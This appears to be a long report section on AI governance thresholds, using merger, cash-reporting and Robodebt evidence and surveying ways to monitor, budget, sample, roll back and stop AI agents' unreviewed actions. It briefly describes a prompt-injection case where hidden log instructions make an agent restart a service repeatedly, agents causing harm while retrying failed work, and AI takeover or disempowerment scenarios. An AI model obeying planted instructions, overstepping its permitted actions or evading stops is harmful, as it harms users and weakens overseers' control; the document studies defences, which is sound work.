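Some harms are hard to attribute to any mistake. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity had fallen by 25% relative to similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or got less help from it. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead does nothing wrong and may get a faster answer. But if thousands of people do this, fewer answers are posted where others can use them.

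In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies a similar idea to the largest risks from AI. The usual "decisive" account involves an overwhelming event, such as an uncontrollable AI system taking power. In her "accumulative" account, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption reinforce each other and weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. For example, a cyberattack on the power grid is harder to manage if fake messages have taught people to distrust official warnings.

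If Kasirzadeh is right, a law focused on single incidents with more than 50 deaths could miss most of the gradual harm that leads to collapse. But societies repair damage and adapt, so her account holds only if harm accumulates faster than people can repair it. That is difficult to test in advance because almost any social problem could count as a step towards collapse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific mechanism, which doesn't require any AI system to disobey its owner. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, they depend on people less. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to keep its citizens content, and those companies can use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Competition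 discourages companies from holding back, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to a faster rival.

Critics reply that if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, people could ask them to warn of any loss of human influence and help prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because people may see the problem and still be unable to coordinate. A central question in the disagreement is therefore whether democratic governments could tax automated companies and limit their political influence.

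Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object more narrowly that delegation alone does not show that disempowerment would be permanent. They accept that it could happen without a disaster, but people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Arguing convincingly that disempowerment would be permanent requires explaining how each of these would disappear.

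The available evidence on delegation supports this caution. Anthropic found that newer users gave Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, and they can switch approvals back on at any time. Part of the increase may come from people changing default settings they never liked.

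A company can still become less able to take work back from an AI agent. Suppose it gives its accounts to an agent and its last bookkeeper leaves. It can hire another one next month. After ten years, it may have nobody who understands the old records and few trained bookkeepers to hire. Each year's decision to keep the agent was reversible when the company made it, so no decision would obviously have triggered an approval gate.

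### What incident databases can tell us

Ideally, records of past incidents would show how much harm falls below the legal thresholds. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm caused by AI, mostly from the press, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to grade the severity of the database's entries.

Nearly all entries are bound to fall below California's threshold for catastrophic harm, since a typical entry describes a deepfake, a wrongful arrest or a bad answer from a chatbot. But that is weak evidence about whether the threshold is sensible. A fire service would be right to prepare for the few fires that kill dozens, even though most fires kill nobody.

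The share of total harm would be more useful, but it is very sensitive to missing reports. Suppose a database contains 999 incidents that each cost $100,000 and one that costs $1 billion. The small incidents account for about 9% of the harm. If journalists reported only one small incident in ten, their true share would be about 50%.

Small harms are especially likely to be missing. A newspaper may cover a chatbot that insults a customer, but probably not 10,000 refused refunds that nobody has connected. Reports also tend to focus on famous companies and English-speaking countries. Many omit the number of victims or the financial loss, so whoever grades them has to guess.

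The results also depend on what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for Robodebt, even though the scheme did not use AI. If each of its 433,000 debts were a separate incident, each would fall far below California's $1 billion threshold for damage. If the whole scheme were one incident, the money claimed would exceed 1 billion Australian dollars, but the money collected would not. Slow social change may produce no incident to record.

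### Do other laws already cover this?

Supporters of narrow AI rules argue that other laws already deal with much of the harm those rules leave out. These other laws usually apply whether or not AI was involved and however small the harm was. The argument depends on whether these laws cover the harm in question, whether anyone enforces them, and whether a new AI law leaves them in place.

| Harm | Law that may apply | Likely difficulty |
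|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused refunds | Consumer and contract law | Few customers notice or complain |
| Private files opened | Privacy and computer misuse law | Some offences require a person to have intended the access |
| Permitted steps that combine | Negligence or product liability | Proving which step or company caused the damage |
| Bad advice | Consumer law and negligence | Proving that the person relied on it |
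| Biased decisions | Discrimination law | Finding the pattern across many people |
| Growing dependence on AI | Competition and employment law, in part | Often no unlawful act and no individual victim |

The Moffatt case is a favorable example for the argument that existing law can cover small harms. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal did not need an AI law to do so, and the small amount did not prevent the claim from succeeding.

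The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, cover software and compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as a refused refund. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI.

Social security law already covered Robodebt, because it required the department to use actual fortnightly income. The failure was in enforcement. The Commission found that the tribunal, the ombudsman, the information commissioner's office and the office that coordinates government legal services had been ineffective in stopping the scheme. Officials first withheld legal advice from the ombudsman, then gave him a false explanation of it. Beach considered that the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, but the scheme continued for more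 than two years afterwards.

Compensation took longer still. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that people received about A$112 million in 2022 under an earlier agreement. The additional A$475 million came only in June 2026, almost ten years after the full launch and after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. Under Beach's orders, legal costs, the litigation funder's commission and distribution costs could total up to A$108.5 million. A class action can make small claims worth bringing, but it is a slow and expensive way to remedy the harm.

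The refused refunds would be even harder to pursue. If 1% of the 10,000 customers sued and won their $40, the retailer would pay $4,000 for mistakes that cost customers $400,000. In Shavell's terms, the chance of being sued is far too low to make the retailer careful. A consumer regulator could act for all the customers, but someone would first have to find the pattern of mistaken refusals in records that the retailer controls.

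People also need to know that a decision was automated and how to challenge it. Zhu and Cai point out that people affected by an agent may never have given it any authority, so they need their own ways to receive notice, contest decisions and get a remedy. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear way to have them reviewed.

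A narrow AI law doesn't have to displace these other protections. The EU AI Act leaves data protection and consumer law in force, and California's SB 53 adds its duties to those in other laws. Harms are more likely to go uncovered when a legislature combines a narrow law with a ban on further rules. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, though they could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like other software. Under that ban, a state that found a gap in its consumer law could not have closed it with a rule aimed at AI. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

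A narrow regime can also weaken other laws without formally changing them. Australian ministers and officials cited the ombudsman's 2017 report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, although the ombudsman had decided not to question the legal authority for income averaging. A company could similarly cite an official finding that its system was not high-impact as evidence that the system was safe. Such a finding would mean only that the system did not need the extra review, so a court hearing a customer's claim should give it little weight.

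## Does a threshold push activity below it?

Some actions are small whether or not there is a limit. The retailer's wrongly refused refunds were $40 each before it set a limit on payments, and would still be $40 without it. Other actions are small because of a limit. If spending $5,000 or more requires slow approval, a department that wants to spend $5,300 has a reason to spend $4,999 instead. The best measurements of this effect come from company mergers and cash deposits, where US law has used dollar thresholds for about 50 years.

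### What people gain by staying below

Suppose approval costs a department $150 in staff time and delay. Let $v(x)$ be what a purchase of $x$ dollars is worth to the department, after paying for it. A department that would ideally spend $x$ gains by stopping just under the threshold $T$ if

$$v(x) - v(T) < R$$

where $R$ is the cost of review. If the last $300 of a $5,300 order is worth only $100 to the department, it will trim the order. If the last $2,000 of a $7,000 order is worth $600, it will ask for approval. Trimming therefore affects only purchases slightly above the line.

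Splitting can affect much larger orders. A $40,000 order can be split into nine smaller ones, which is worthwhile if the eight extra orders cost less than $150 to place. Relabelling works for orders of any size. If "supplies" are exempt and nobody checks the label, even a $400,000 order can go through as "supplies".

Lowering the threshold does little about avoidance, because people then have a reason to stay below the new one.

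A threshold can also encourage people to attempt actions below it that they would otherwise have avoided entirely because they would have expected a reviewer to stop them. The merger evidence is mostly about this loss of deterrence.

### Mergers after 2001

Merger review works like an approval gate. Companies planning a large merger must notify the US antitrust agencies and wait, usually 10 to 30 days, before closing the deal. Congress created the requirement in 1976 because completed mergers are very hard to undo. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, describes how the government spent 17 years challenging one gas company's purchase of its only potential rival.

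In February 2001, the minimum size at which a merger required notification rose from about $15 million to $50 million, while the legal test for a harmful merger stayed the same. Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) used this change to study what happens when smaller mergers no longer require notification.

He compared newly exempt mergers with mergers that were large enough to need notification throughout. Within each group, he compared mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to reduce competition, with other mergers. If $C$ is the number of mergers between competitors, $O$ the number of other mergers and $\Delta$ the change after 2001, the effect he wanted is

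$$(\Delta C - \Delta O)_{\text{newly exempt}} - (\Delta C - \Delta O)_{\text{never exempt}}$$

A recession that reduced all mergers equally would cancel out, as would a general trend toward buying competitors. The yearly averages come from the *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018).

| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications, newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
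| Investigations, newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Completed mergers, newly exempt | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Notifications, never-exempt deals | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations, never-exempt deals | 286 | 250 |
| Completed mergers, never exempt | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Blocked mergers, all sizes | 13 | 9 |

The agencies investigated about 7.5% of the deals in the newly exempt group before the change and about 0.8% afterwards. The rate for never-exempt deals rose only slightly, from 19% to 20%. Some of the investigation counts for exempt deals are estimates, because Wollmann had figures from only one of the two agencies and doubled them.

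He estimates that the change led to 324 extra mergers a year between competitors. The increase is relative to the comparison groups; the total number of newly exempt mergers fell by a quarter. The estimate falls to 235 without deals above $150 million and to 241 without software companies. The companies bought in the extra mergers had combined revenue of roughly $53 billion to $61 billion over ten years.

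Few of the extra deals seem to be larger ones that companies shrank to fit under the threshold. If many were, mergers between competitors should have become less common just above $50 million. Among never-exempt deals worth up to $150 million, the frequency of these mergers changed by less than 1% relative to other mergers, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny, which fits a loss of deterrence.

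### What the merger study leaves open

Stapp accepts the finding that the exemption increased merger activity but objects to treating it as evidence of harm. Wollmann's industry categories are much broader than the markets in which companies compete, so two funeral homes in different states would count as competitors. In 52 of 80 older cartel indictments, the category was at least 100 times as large as the apparent market. Blocked mergers were also too rare to show whether the agencies were stopping fewer bad deals, and companies may have made some of the extra deals because they were now cheaper.

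Later work on kidney dialysis partly addresses his point. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, exempt dialysis mergers almost completely escaped enforcement and reduced the quality of care. Requiring notification of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. Dialysis is a favourable case for review because patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far for it, so these figures don't carry over to most industries.

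The 2019 study also left out the roughly 60% of deals with no published value. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023) found that mergers between competitors rose among those deals too. By 2011, deals without a published value had increased by nearly 50% relative to deals with one. The agencies can challenge an exempt merger if they hear about it, so companies have a reason not to publicize its terms. A threshold can therefore make the activity below it more common and harder to see.

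Wollmann could not test directly for deals deliberately priced just under the $50 million threshold, because negotiators like round numbers. His data included 293 deals at exactly $50 million. Since 2005, however, the threshold has changed every year, usually to a less round number.

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2021), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, studied deals from 2001 to 2019 and found unusually many just below the notification threshold. The cluster moved with the threshold each year and did not appear in the hotel and property industries, where deals never need notification. Buyers paid lower premiums in these deals and were more likely to promise extra payments later, which leave more room for judgement about what a deal is worth. When direct competitors merged this way, the share prices of competing firms rose, and in retail, product prices rose too. These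 price increases are better evidence of harm than a count of mergers, although competitors' shares can also rise because investors expect someone to buy those firms next.

Newer evidence is mixed. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* finds that the 2001 change was associated with more repeat buyers and more deals within an industry, as expected, but also with a shift towards larger deals. Notification can also discourage useful activity. In *Antitrust, Anti-Activism* (2026), Partnoy reports that activist investors, who buy shares to press for changes at a company, are about 10% less likely to target firms where merger rules would force them to reveal their stake early.

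### The $10,000 cash report

Banks, casinos and some other businesses in the United States must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The reports help investigators trace money laundering, tax fraud and drug sales. A customer who brings in $18,000 can avoid a report by making two deposits of $9,000 on different days, but splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime called structuring.

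The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes structuring, or splitting transactions to avoid a required report, a separate offence. Since Congress changed the law in 1994, prosecutors have needed to prove only that the defendant's purpose was to evade the report, according to the Department of Justice's *criminal resource manual 2033 structuring*. Someone who splits honest earnings to avoid the report can therefore break the law. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

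People still appear to split transactions to stay below the reporting threshold. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that banks and other institutions reported more than 900,000 suspected cases of this, known as structuring, each year from 2019 to 2023. These cases are unconfirmed, and some of the customers may just dislike giving a bank their personal details. The figure also excludes splitting that nobody noticed.

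Investigators told GAO that the threshold still helps, because criminals who change their behaviour to avoid a cash report can trigger a different kind of report. A series of $9,000 deposits may look more suspicious than a single $18,000 deposit. A threshold that pushes activity below it does less damage if someone is watching for the resulting pattern.

Law enforcement agencies use few of the cash reports. Businesses filed about 167 million in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and agencies accessed 5.4% of them through the government's main search system during that period. In 2023, they accessed less than 3% of those 167 million reports through that system and their own databases combined.

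"Accessed" is a rough measure of use. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading them, or learn something from a page of search results without opening a report. Almost all the agencies GAO surveyed had used cash reports, and an estimated 91% considered them important. But 64% thought they could have worked about as efficiently with reports of suspicious activity instead.

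IRS criminal investigators defend the current threshold, citing a 98% conviction rate in their cases that used bank reports. That rate covers several kinds of report, so it doesn't show how much the cash reports contributed.

### How a fixed threshold spreads

The cash threshold has been $10,000 since 1972. GAO calculates that it would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with prices. In real terms it has fallen by 86% without anyone deciding to lower it, so it now covers much more ordinary business.

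The number of reports rose from 12.9 million in 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation and better software for finding reportable transactions both pushed the number up, while card payments held it down by replacing some cash. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

GAO estimates from government figures that a report costs $3.40 on average. Most of the banks and credit unions that discussed the estimate put their own cost at $10 to $81 per report. The 2023 reports therefore cost about $71 million in total by GAO's estimate, and between $209 million and $1.7 billion by the institutions' estimates.

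If the threshold were raised, investigators would also lose reports they use. A $20,000 threshold would have removed 65% of the 2023 reports, but investigators access more reports of $20,000 or less than reports of larger amounts, because there are so many of the smaller ones. An estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies thought a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime.

Congress has been pressing for higher thresholds. *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. In a June 2026 letter, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained that a proposed rule had left the thresholds unchanged. The committee counted about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, according to the law firm Orrick's (2026) account of the letter.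 *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that the threshold was still $10,000 in July 2026, although Treasury officials said they might act.

Inflation lowers the real value of a company's approval limit in the same way. If prices rise by 3% a year, an invoice for the same goods as the accounts agent's $4,200 one will pass a $5,000 limit in about six years. The approver's queue will grow with cases the company originally considered too small to review.

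Cheaper chips can bring more developers over a fixed limit on computing power, while more efficient training can let equally capable models stay under it. Adjusting the limit for inflation would not correct either problem.

### What carries over to AI

None of these merger and cash studies covers AI, so they suggest where to expect avoidance without showing how common it is.

A revenue threshold probably gives AI developers little reason to stay small. California's SB 53 imposes heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Suppose those duties cost a developer $2 million a year and it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it earns. It would then give up at most $10 million of revenue to avoid them, so only a company that would otherwise earn between $500 million and $510 million would gain by staying under the threshold. A company that doubled its revenue every year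 would pass through that range in about ten days.

A computing limit is easier to stay under. A developer that planned to exceed it by 5% might lose very little by training its model slightly less, while one that planned to use ten times the limit would have to give up much more capability. Avoidance should therefore again be most common among developers whose plans only slightly exceed the limit. Wollmann's results suggest that developers well below the limit may also take risks they would have avoided if they expected a regulator to look.

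Relabelling is a more serious problem for rules about uses of AI than for merger rules, because shrinking a merger costs the seller money, while a company can call a hiring tool "advisory" without changing it. A regulator could check such a label, or US agencies' decisions that 110 federal uses were not high-impact, by measuring how often staff depart from the AI's recommendations. If staff followed them 99% of the time both before and after the label changed, the new label doesn't reflect a change in how the tool is used.

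Dividing a task among agents can have the same effect as structuring, even if no one intends it. Suppose a company gives each of five departments its own purchasing agent with a $5,000 limit. Together, the agents could pay one supplier almost $25,000 in a day without human approval. If the company had good reasons for using five agents, a rule that required proof of intent to evade would miss the problem.

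### Comparing the defences

The simplest defence against splitting is to add related actions together and compare the total with the threshold. This works without proof that anyone split the actions on purpose. The US Treasury introduced such a rule for cash in 1987, and SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own.

It is hard to decide which transactions count as related. Banks told GAO that the cash rules were unclear to them. Some record who is making any transaction of $500 or more, in case later ones bring the day's total above $10,000, while others wait until a single transaction exceeds $10,000. One bank had reports naming more than 750 parties, and investigators said that such large reports can combine unrelated transactions.

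For the five purchasing agents, the natural total to track is everything they together pay one supplier. A supplier that sends a $1,300 invoice every week would stay under a $5,000 limit if payments were totaled weekly, but would exceed it if they were totaled over four weeks. A longer period catches slower splitting but sends more routine payments to the approver.

Penalties are more useful against false labels, because adding up the amounts doesn't help when a use is in the wrong category. But they work only if somebody discovers the false label and can prove that it was more than a mistake. US merger law forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid notification, yet Kepler and colleagues found deals clustered below the notification threshold. Manipulation is hard to prove in these cases because a company can usually give another reason for a slightly lower price.

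A reviewer can also have the power to call in cases below the threshold. This is the most flexible defence, since it can catch splitting, false labels and small actions that are unusually dangerous. But the reviewer has to know about the case. The US antitrust agencies kept their power to challenge exempt mergers after 2001, but their investigations of newly exempt deals fell to about 12 a year. In 2020, one of the agencies ordered the five largest US technology companies to disclose their past acquisitions and learned of more than 1,000 mergers that the companies had never reported.

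The White House's regulatory reviewers used a similar power much more often because agencies had to send them a list of planned regulations. The reviewers reclassified 261 of these in six months. An AI regulator would likewise need a register of exempt uses, like the one the European Commission proposed dropping in 2025.

Scheduled revision deals with drift, but it doesn't stop people from staying just below the new threshold. The merger threshold now rises automatically with national income. Haynes Boone's *Updated HSR Thresholds Take Effect With Status of HSR Form in Limbo* (2026) reports an increase from $126.4 million to $133.9 million in February 2026. National income normally grows faster than prices, so this formula tends to narrow the regime's scope over time, again without a new decision.

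An automatic adjustment also preserves any mistake in the original number. An AI regime would do better to adjust dollar limits for inflation each year and have someone reconsider them every few years, using records of which reviewed cases turned out to matter. Limits on computing need to be reconsidered more often, because no price index tracks what a given amount of training can produce.

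## How can the uncovered actions be watched without reviewing each one?

The retailer in the refund example can revise its payment threshold every year and still never review a wrongly refused refund. To find such errors, it has to watch the actions that go ahead without approval. Several methods take much less work than reviewing every action, but none detects all the harm that uncovered actions cause.

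### A budget for irreversible actions

An approval gate looks at one action at a time, so it can miss a large total. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an "irreversibility budget" to limit the total for military AI agents. Each tool call $a$ gets a score $\iota(a)$ from 0 to 1. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The system keeps a running total:

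$$I(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \iota(a_j)$$

When the total reaches the budget the commander set, the agent must stop until a person authorises it to continue. It must also show its planned tool calls and how much of the budget they would use, so the commander can step in earlier.

Suppose a company lets a sales agent email customers without approval, scores each email 0.1 and sets a budget of 2. The agent stops after 20 emails and waits for a person to authorise more. If it is quoting the wrong price, the mistake reaches 20 customers instead of 10,000. An agent that sends 100 emails a day would need five authorisations instead of 100, but each stop is useful only if the person reads some of the emails before letting the agent continue.

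Sahoo reports no test of the budget and says that the framework's measures still need to be calibrated against data. In the proposal's hypothetical mission, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each and a shared limit of 25. Without the shared limit, they could use 40 in total.

Adding up scores also misses some of the harm that a narrow scope leaves uncovered. Deleting a backup and overwriting the live database might score 0.1 each, for a total of 0.2, even though the two steps together destroy the data. A refused refund would presumably score 0 because the retailer can pay the next day, so the refund agent could wrongly refuse 10,000 customers without using any of its budget. Sahoo also warns that an enemy could trigger the framework's restrictions to disable the agents.

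In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) tested a version in dollars, though only in simulation. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company would tolerate $250,000 of exposure to loss in a trading day. A warning of rising prices then prompted many of them to try to buy at once. With only individual limits, exposure exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerated amount. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times that amount.

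In the simulation, a shared budget kept every run within the limit. Before an order goes out, the system reserves a charge for it and refuses the order if the charge would overdraw the budget of the agent, its workflow or the company. The charge is a cautious estimate of the company's loss after any recovery. In the simulation, it was 52% of the order's value, while the average loss was 25%. The $250,000 budget therefore allowed about $481,000 of orders, with an average loss of about $120,000.

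The budget let through all the routine orders before the price warning but only 14% of the orders during the rush, and some of the rest might have been good purchases. It also relies on each order being charged correctly. If someone classes a final order as refundable, or one event causes losses on many orders at once, real losses can exceed the budget. The simulation shows that a shared account can stop a fleet from overspending, but a company would still have to work out how much each action could cost.

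A company can instead base its limits on how agents usually behave. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that is allowed to restart a service. An attacker could hide instructions in a log that make the agent restart the service repeatedly, which would keep it offline even though each restart is allowed. Their system tracks the number of tool calls an agent makes, the number of calls that change something and the amount of text it processes. It compares each figure with the 95th percentile for similar past tasks.

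When a count passes its limit, the system prompts the agent to reconsider and raises that limit by half. After six prompts, the limit is more than 11 times its original level, so a persistent agent can continue unless a person steps in. Normal tasks can also trigger these prompts, because the system sets each limit so that about 5% of them exceed it.

On the hardest of four benchmarks, the system cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%. It also restricted which tools the agent could use and enforced limits in the user's request, such as who could receive an email, so the result doesn't show how much the running totals contributed. The running totals would not catch the refund agent, because it makes a normal number of calls while applying a wrong rule about gift receipts.

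### Checking a random sample

Random checks can find the refund error. If a company checks a share $s$ of uncovered actions and an error occurs $n$ times, the chance of checking at least one instance is

$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

With $s$ at 2% and $n$ at 100, this is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

| Times the error occurs | Chance that a 2% sample includes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
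| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

The checker also has to recognise the error. If she recognises only half of the errors in the actions she reviews, the chance of finding an error that occurs 100 times falls from 87% to 63%.

For the retailer, a 2% sample means checking 10,000 refund decisions a year. If each check took 38.6 seconds, the time volunteers took with a full log in Hossain and colleagues' study, the year's checks would cost about $4,300 at $40 an hour. On average, a checker would find the first wrong refusal after the agent had made about 50 of them, or roughly two days' worth. Customers would have lost about $2,000 by then, compared with $400,000 if the errors continued all year.

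The retailer saves the difference only if it corrects the rule. The first wrong refusal will look like an isolated mistake, and if the checker only refunds that customer, she will see about 200 more that year. The Australian government did something similar with Robodebt when it kept cancelling individual debts without correcting the method that produced them. The checker should instead search the log for other refusals with the same cause.

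A 2% sample has only a 2% chance of including an error that occurs once, and the company would have to check half of all actions to raise that chance to 50%. In the earlier example, the accounts agent takes ten dangerous uncovered actions a year. If they are unrelated, a 2% sample has only an 18% chance of including any of them. The check also comes after the action, when the harm may be permanent.

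The sample can be better targeted with little extra work. A 2% sample of the accounts agent's uncovered actions is about 20 a day. If a newly connected tool accounts for ten of the day's actions, checking half of them adds about five checks and gives an even chance of seeing a one-off mistake there.

To catch harmful combinations, a company should sample whole sessions instead of separate calls. If it samples 2% of calls independently, the chance of picking both the call that deletes the backup and the one that overwrites the database is 1 in 2,500. If it samples 2% of sessions and reads each in full, the chance is 1 in 50 when both calls are in the same session. The checker reads about the same number of calls either way.

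### Making more actions reversible

A company can also change its systems so that fewer mistakes are permanent. This is the best protection against a one-off error that sampling is likely to miss, but someone still has to notice the error while there is time to undo it.

| Change | How it works | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed sending | The mail server holds each message for ten minutes | Every message arrives later | Nobody notices the mistake within ten minutes |
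| Recoverable deletion | Deleted files go to a bin that the agent can't empty | Storage, and private data kept for longer | The agent overwrites a file instead of deleting it |
| Staged release | A change reaches 1% of customers first | A slower launch | The fault appears only in rare cases |
| Tested backups | Engineers regularly restore a copy to check that it works | Storage and staff time | The loss includes work done since the last copy |

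A tested backup that the agent can't delete prevents the agent from destroying the company's data in two permitted steps. Staged release limits repeated errors. If an agent emails 100 customers before the other 9,900, and each of the 100 has a 2% chance of reporting a mistake, the company has an 87% chance of hearing about it before the main mailing, by the same formula as for sampling.

Delayed sending makes an email reversible for ten minutes. The reversibility score that Kang and colleagues use can account for such a limit, because a step that can be undone only for a certain time keeps its score until that time runs out, when the score drops to 0. A company could therefore take low-value emails off its approval list and still be able to stop one that someone spots quickly. But once a message containing a patient's records has reached a stranger, the disclosure can't be undone.

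Researchers have also developed ways to return an agent to an earlier point in its work. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment to a checkpoint, and keeps information from the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) tested what to do when a tool fails late in a task. Restoring the conversation and tools to the start of the interrupted turn let the agent finish 27 or 29 of 30 goals, depending on the version of the method.

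These are good results for work inside a system the company controls. They don't carry over to a payment or an email, because the company can't restore its bank or its customers to a checkpoint. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise point out that any rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist for an agent that takes irreversible actions.

### When agents repair their own work

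Letting agents fix their own mistakes would take less work, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had already taken effect. The agent typically rewrote the code and ran it again. They estimate that this caused harm in 24.6% of cases, with a plausible range of 16% to 34%. In two thirds of the harmful cases, the agent repeated something it had already done. In others, it ordered the wrong product or emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled earlier.

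The harm was still there at the end of 49 of the 51 harmful runs identified, including some where it could not be confirmed that the first attempt had changed anything. Most of the confirmed cases came from one shopping application and from older or small models, so current agents may do better.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific problem, in which the service does what the agent asked but the confirmation gets lost. For example, an agent that renews a $1,200 subscription may see an error and charge the customer again. Small open models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. They recovered from a lost confirmation in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete, and agents that simply tried again duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. Despite its name, the benchmark measures how well agents recover from faults, not how well they undo wrong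 actions.

Attaching a unique code to each request partly solves this by letting the service ignore repeats. On the three tasks where the service recognised these codes, the agents always recovered and never duplicated a request. Across all 12 tasks, duplicates fell only to 45% of trials, because half of the services had no protection against repeats.

The code also has to stay the same when the agent retries an operation. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, a model that had to supply its own codes gave the same operation a new code when it retried, and harm did not measurably fall. They also considered treating any call with the same content as a repeat. This rule would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful runs, but it would also have matched necessary changes in 30 runs, such as putting a product back in a cart after an order failed.

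A company should have its own software or staff undo an agent's mistakes where possible, and limit what the agent may delete while trying to fix something.

### Monitoring, and the power to stop an agent

Logs can reveal harm that changes no records, such as an agent opening confidential files, because they include what the agent read. They are easy to keep but useless until someone examines them, and a simple automated search misses a lot. In Trofimov and Novikov's data, a rule that looked for repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm. It couldn't detect a wrong order that the agent placed only once. Trofimov and Novikov recommend comparing the system's resulting state with the task, which requires knowing what the user wanted.

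Anthropic argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require approving every action. It cites the higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users, along with figures from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

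Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. This helps when the agent can tell that it is unsure, but it wouldn't catch the refund agent's mistake, because that agent applies its wrong rule with confidence.

Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run the code and see whether it works. Checking an agent's financial accounts or legal advice may take as much expertise as doing the work. The company running the agent can watch for harmful combinations of steps much better than Anthropic can, because it can see whole sessions.

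Gardhouse and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that agents can work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. They also point out that someone has to foresee a dangerous event to specify the trigger for an emergency stop. Faster agents do more before a person can stop them. If a person takes five minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, the accounts agent will have taken about ten more actions, while an agent that makes ten calls a second will have made 3,000. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so someone who looks every few minutes will mostly see finished work.

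Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also simulated an automatic stop that halted all the agents once losses reached the company's tolerance. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when loss information was instant, and at 2.2 times when it arrived 50 steps late in a 1,000-step day. An automatic stop therefore works reasonably well if a computer can measure the loss immediately. In the refund example, nobody measures the loss, so the stop would never be triggered.

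One answer to the speed objection is to restrict the agent whenever nobody is watching. Sahoo proposes letting an agent take only reversible actions after its operator misses a scheduled check-in, until contact resumes. Operators would also occasionally send the agent small, harmless corrections to test whether it still obeys. The sales agent could follow a similar rule and save its emails as drafts overnight. The restriction has to run outside the agent, as IMDA advises for emergency stops, so that the agent can't remove it.

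Reports from the people affected can reveal errors that don't show up in logs or trigger alarms. If one in ten wrongly refused customers complains, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the first 22 will do so. The retailer will therefore probably hear about the problem early and for free. The hard part is recognizing that separate complaints have the same cause. To do this, the retailer could record which rule the agent applied in each disputed case and have someone examine any rule that three customers have successfully challenged. That might have stopped the gift receipt error in its first week or two. It would do much less for customers who don't know they were entitled to a refund.

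### How good a record should earn more freedom?

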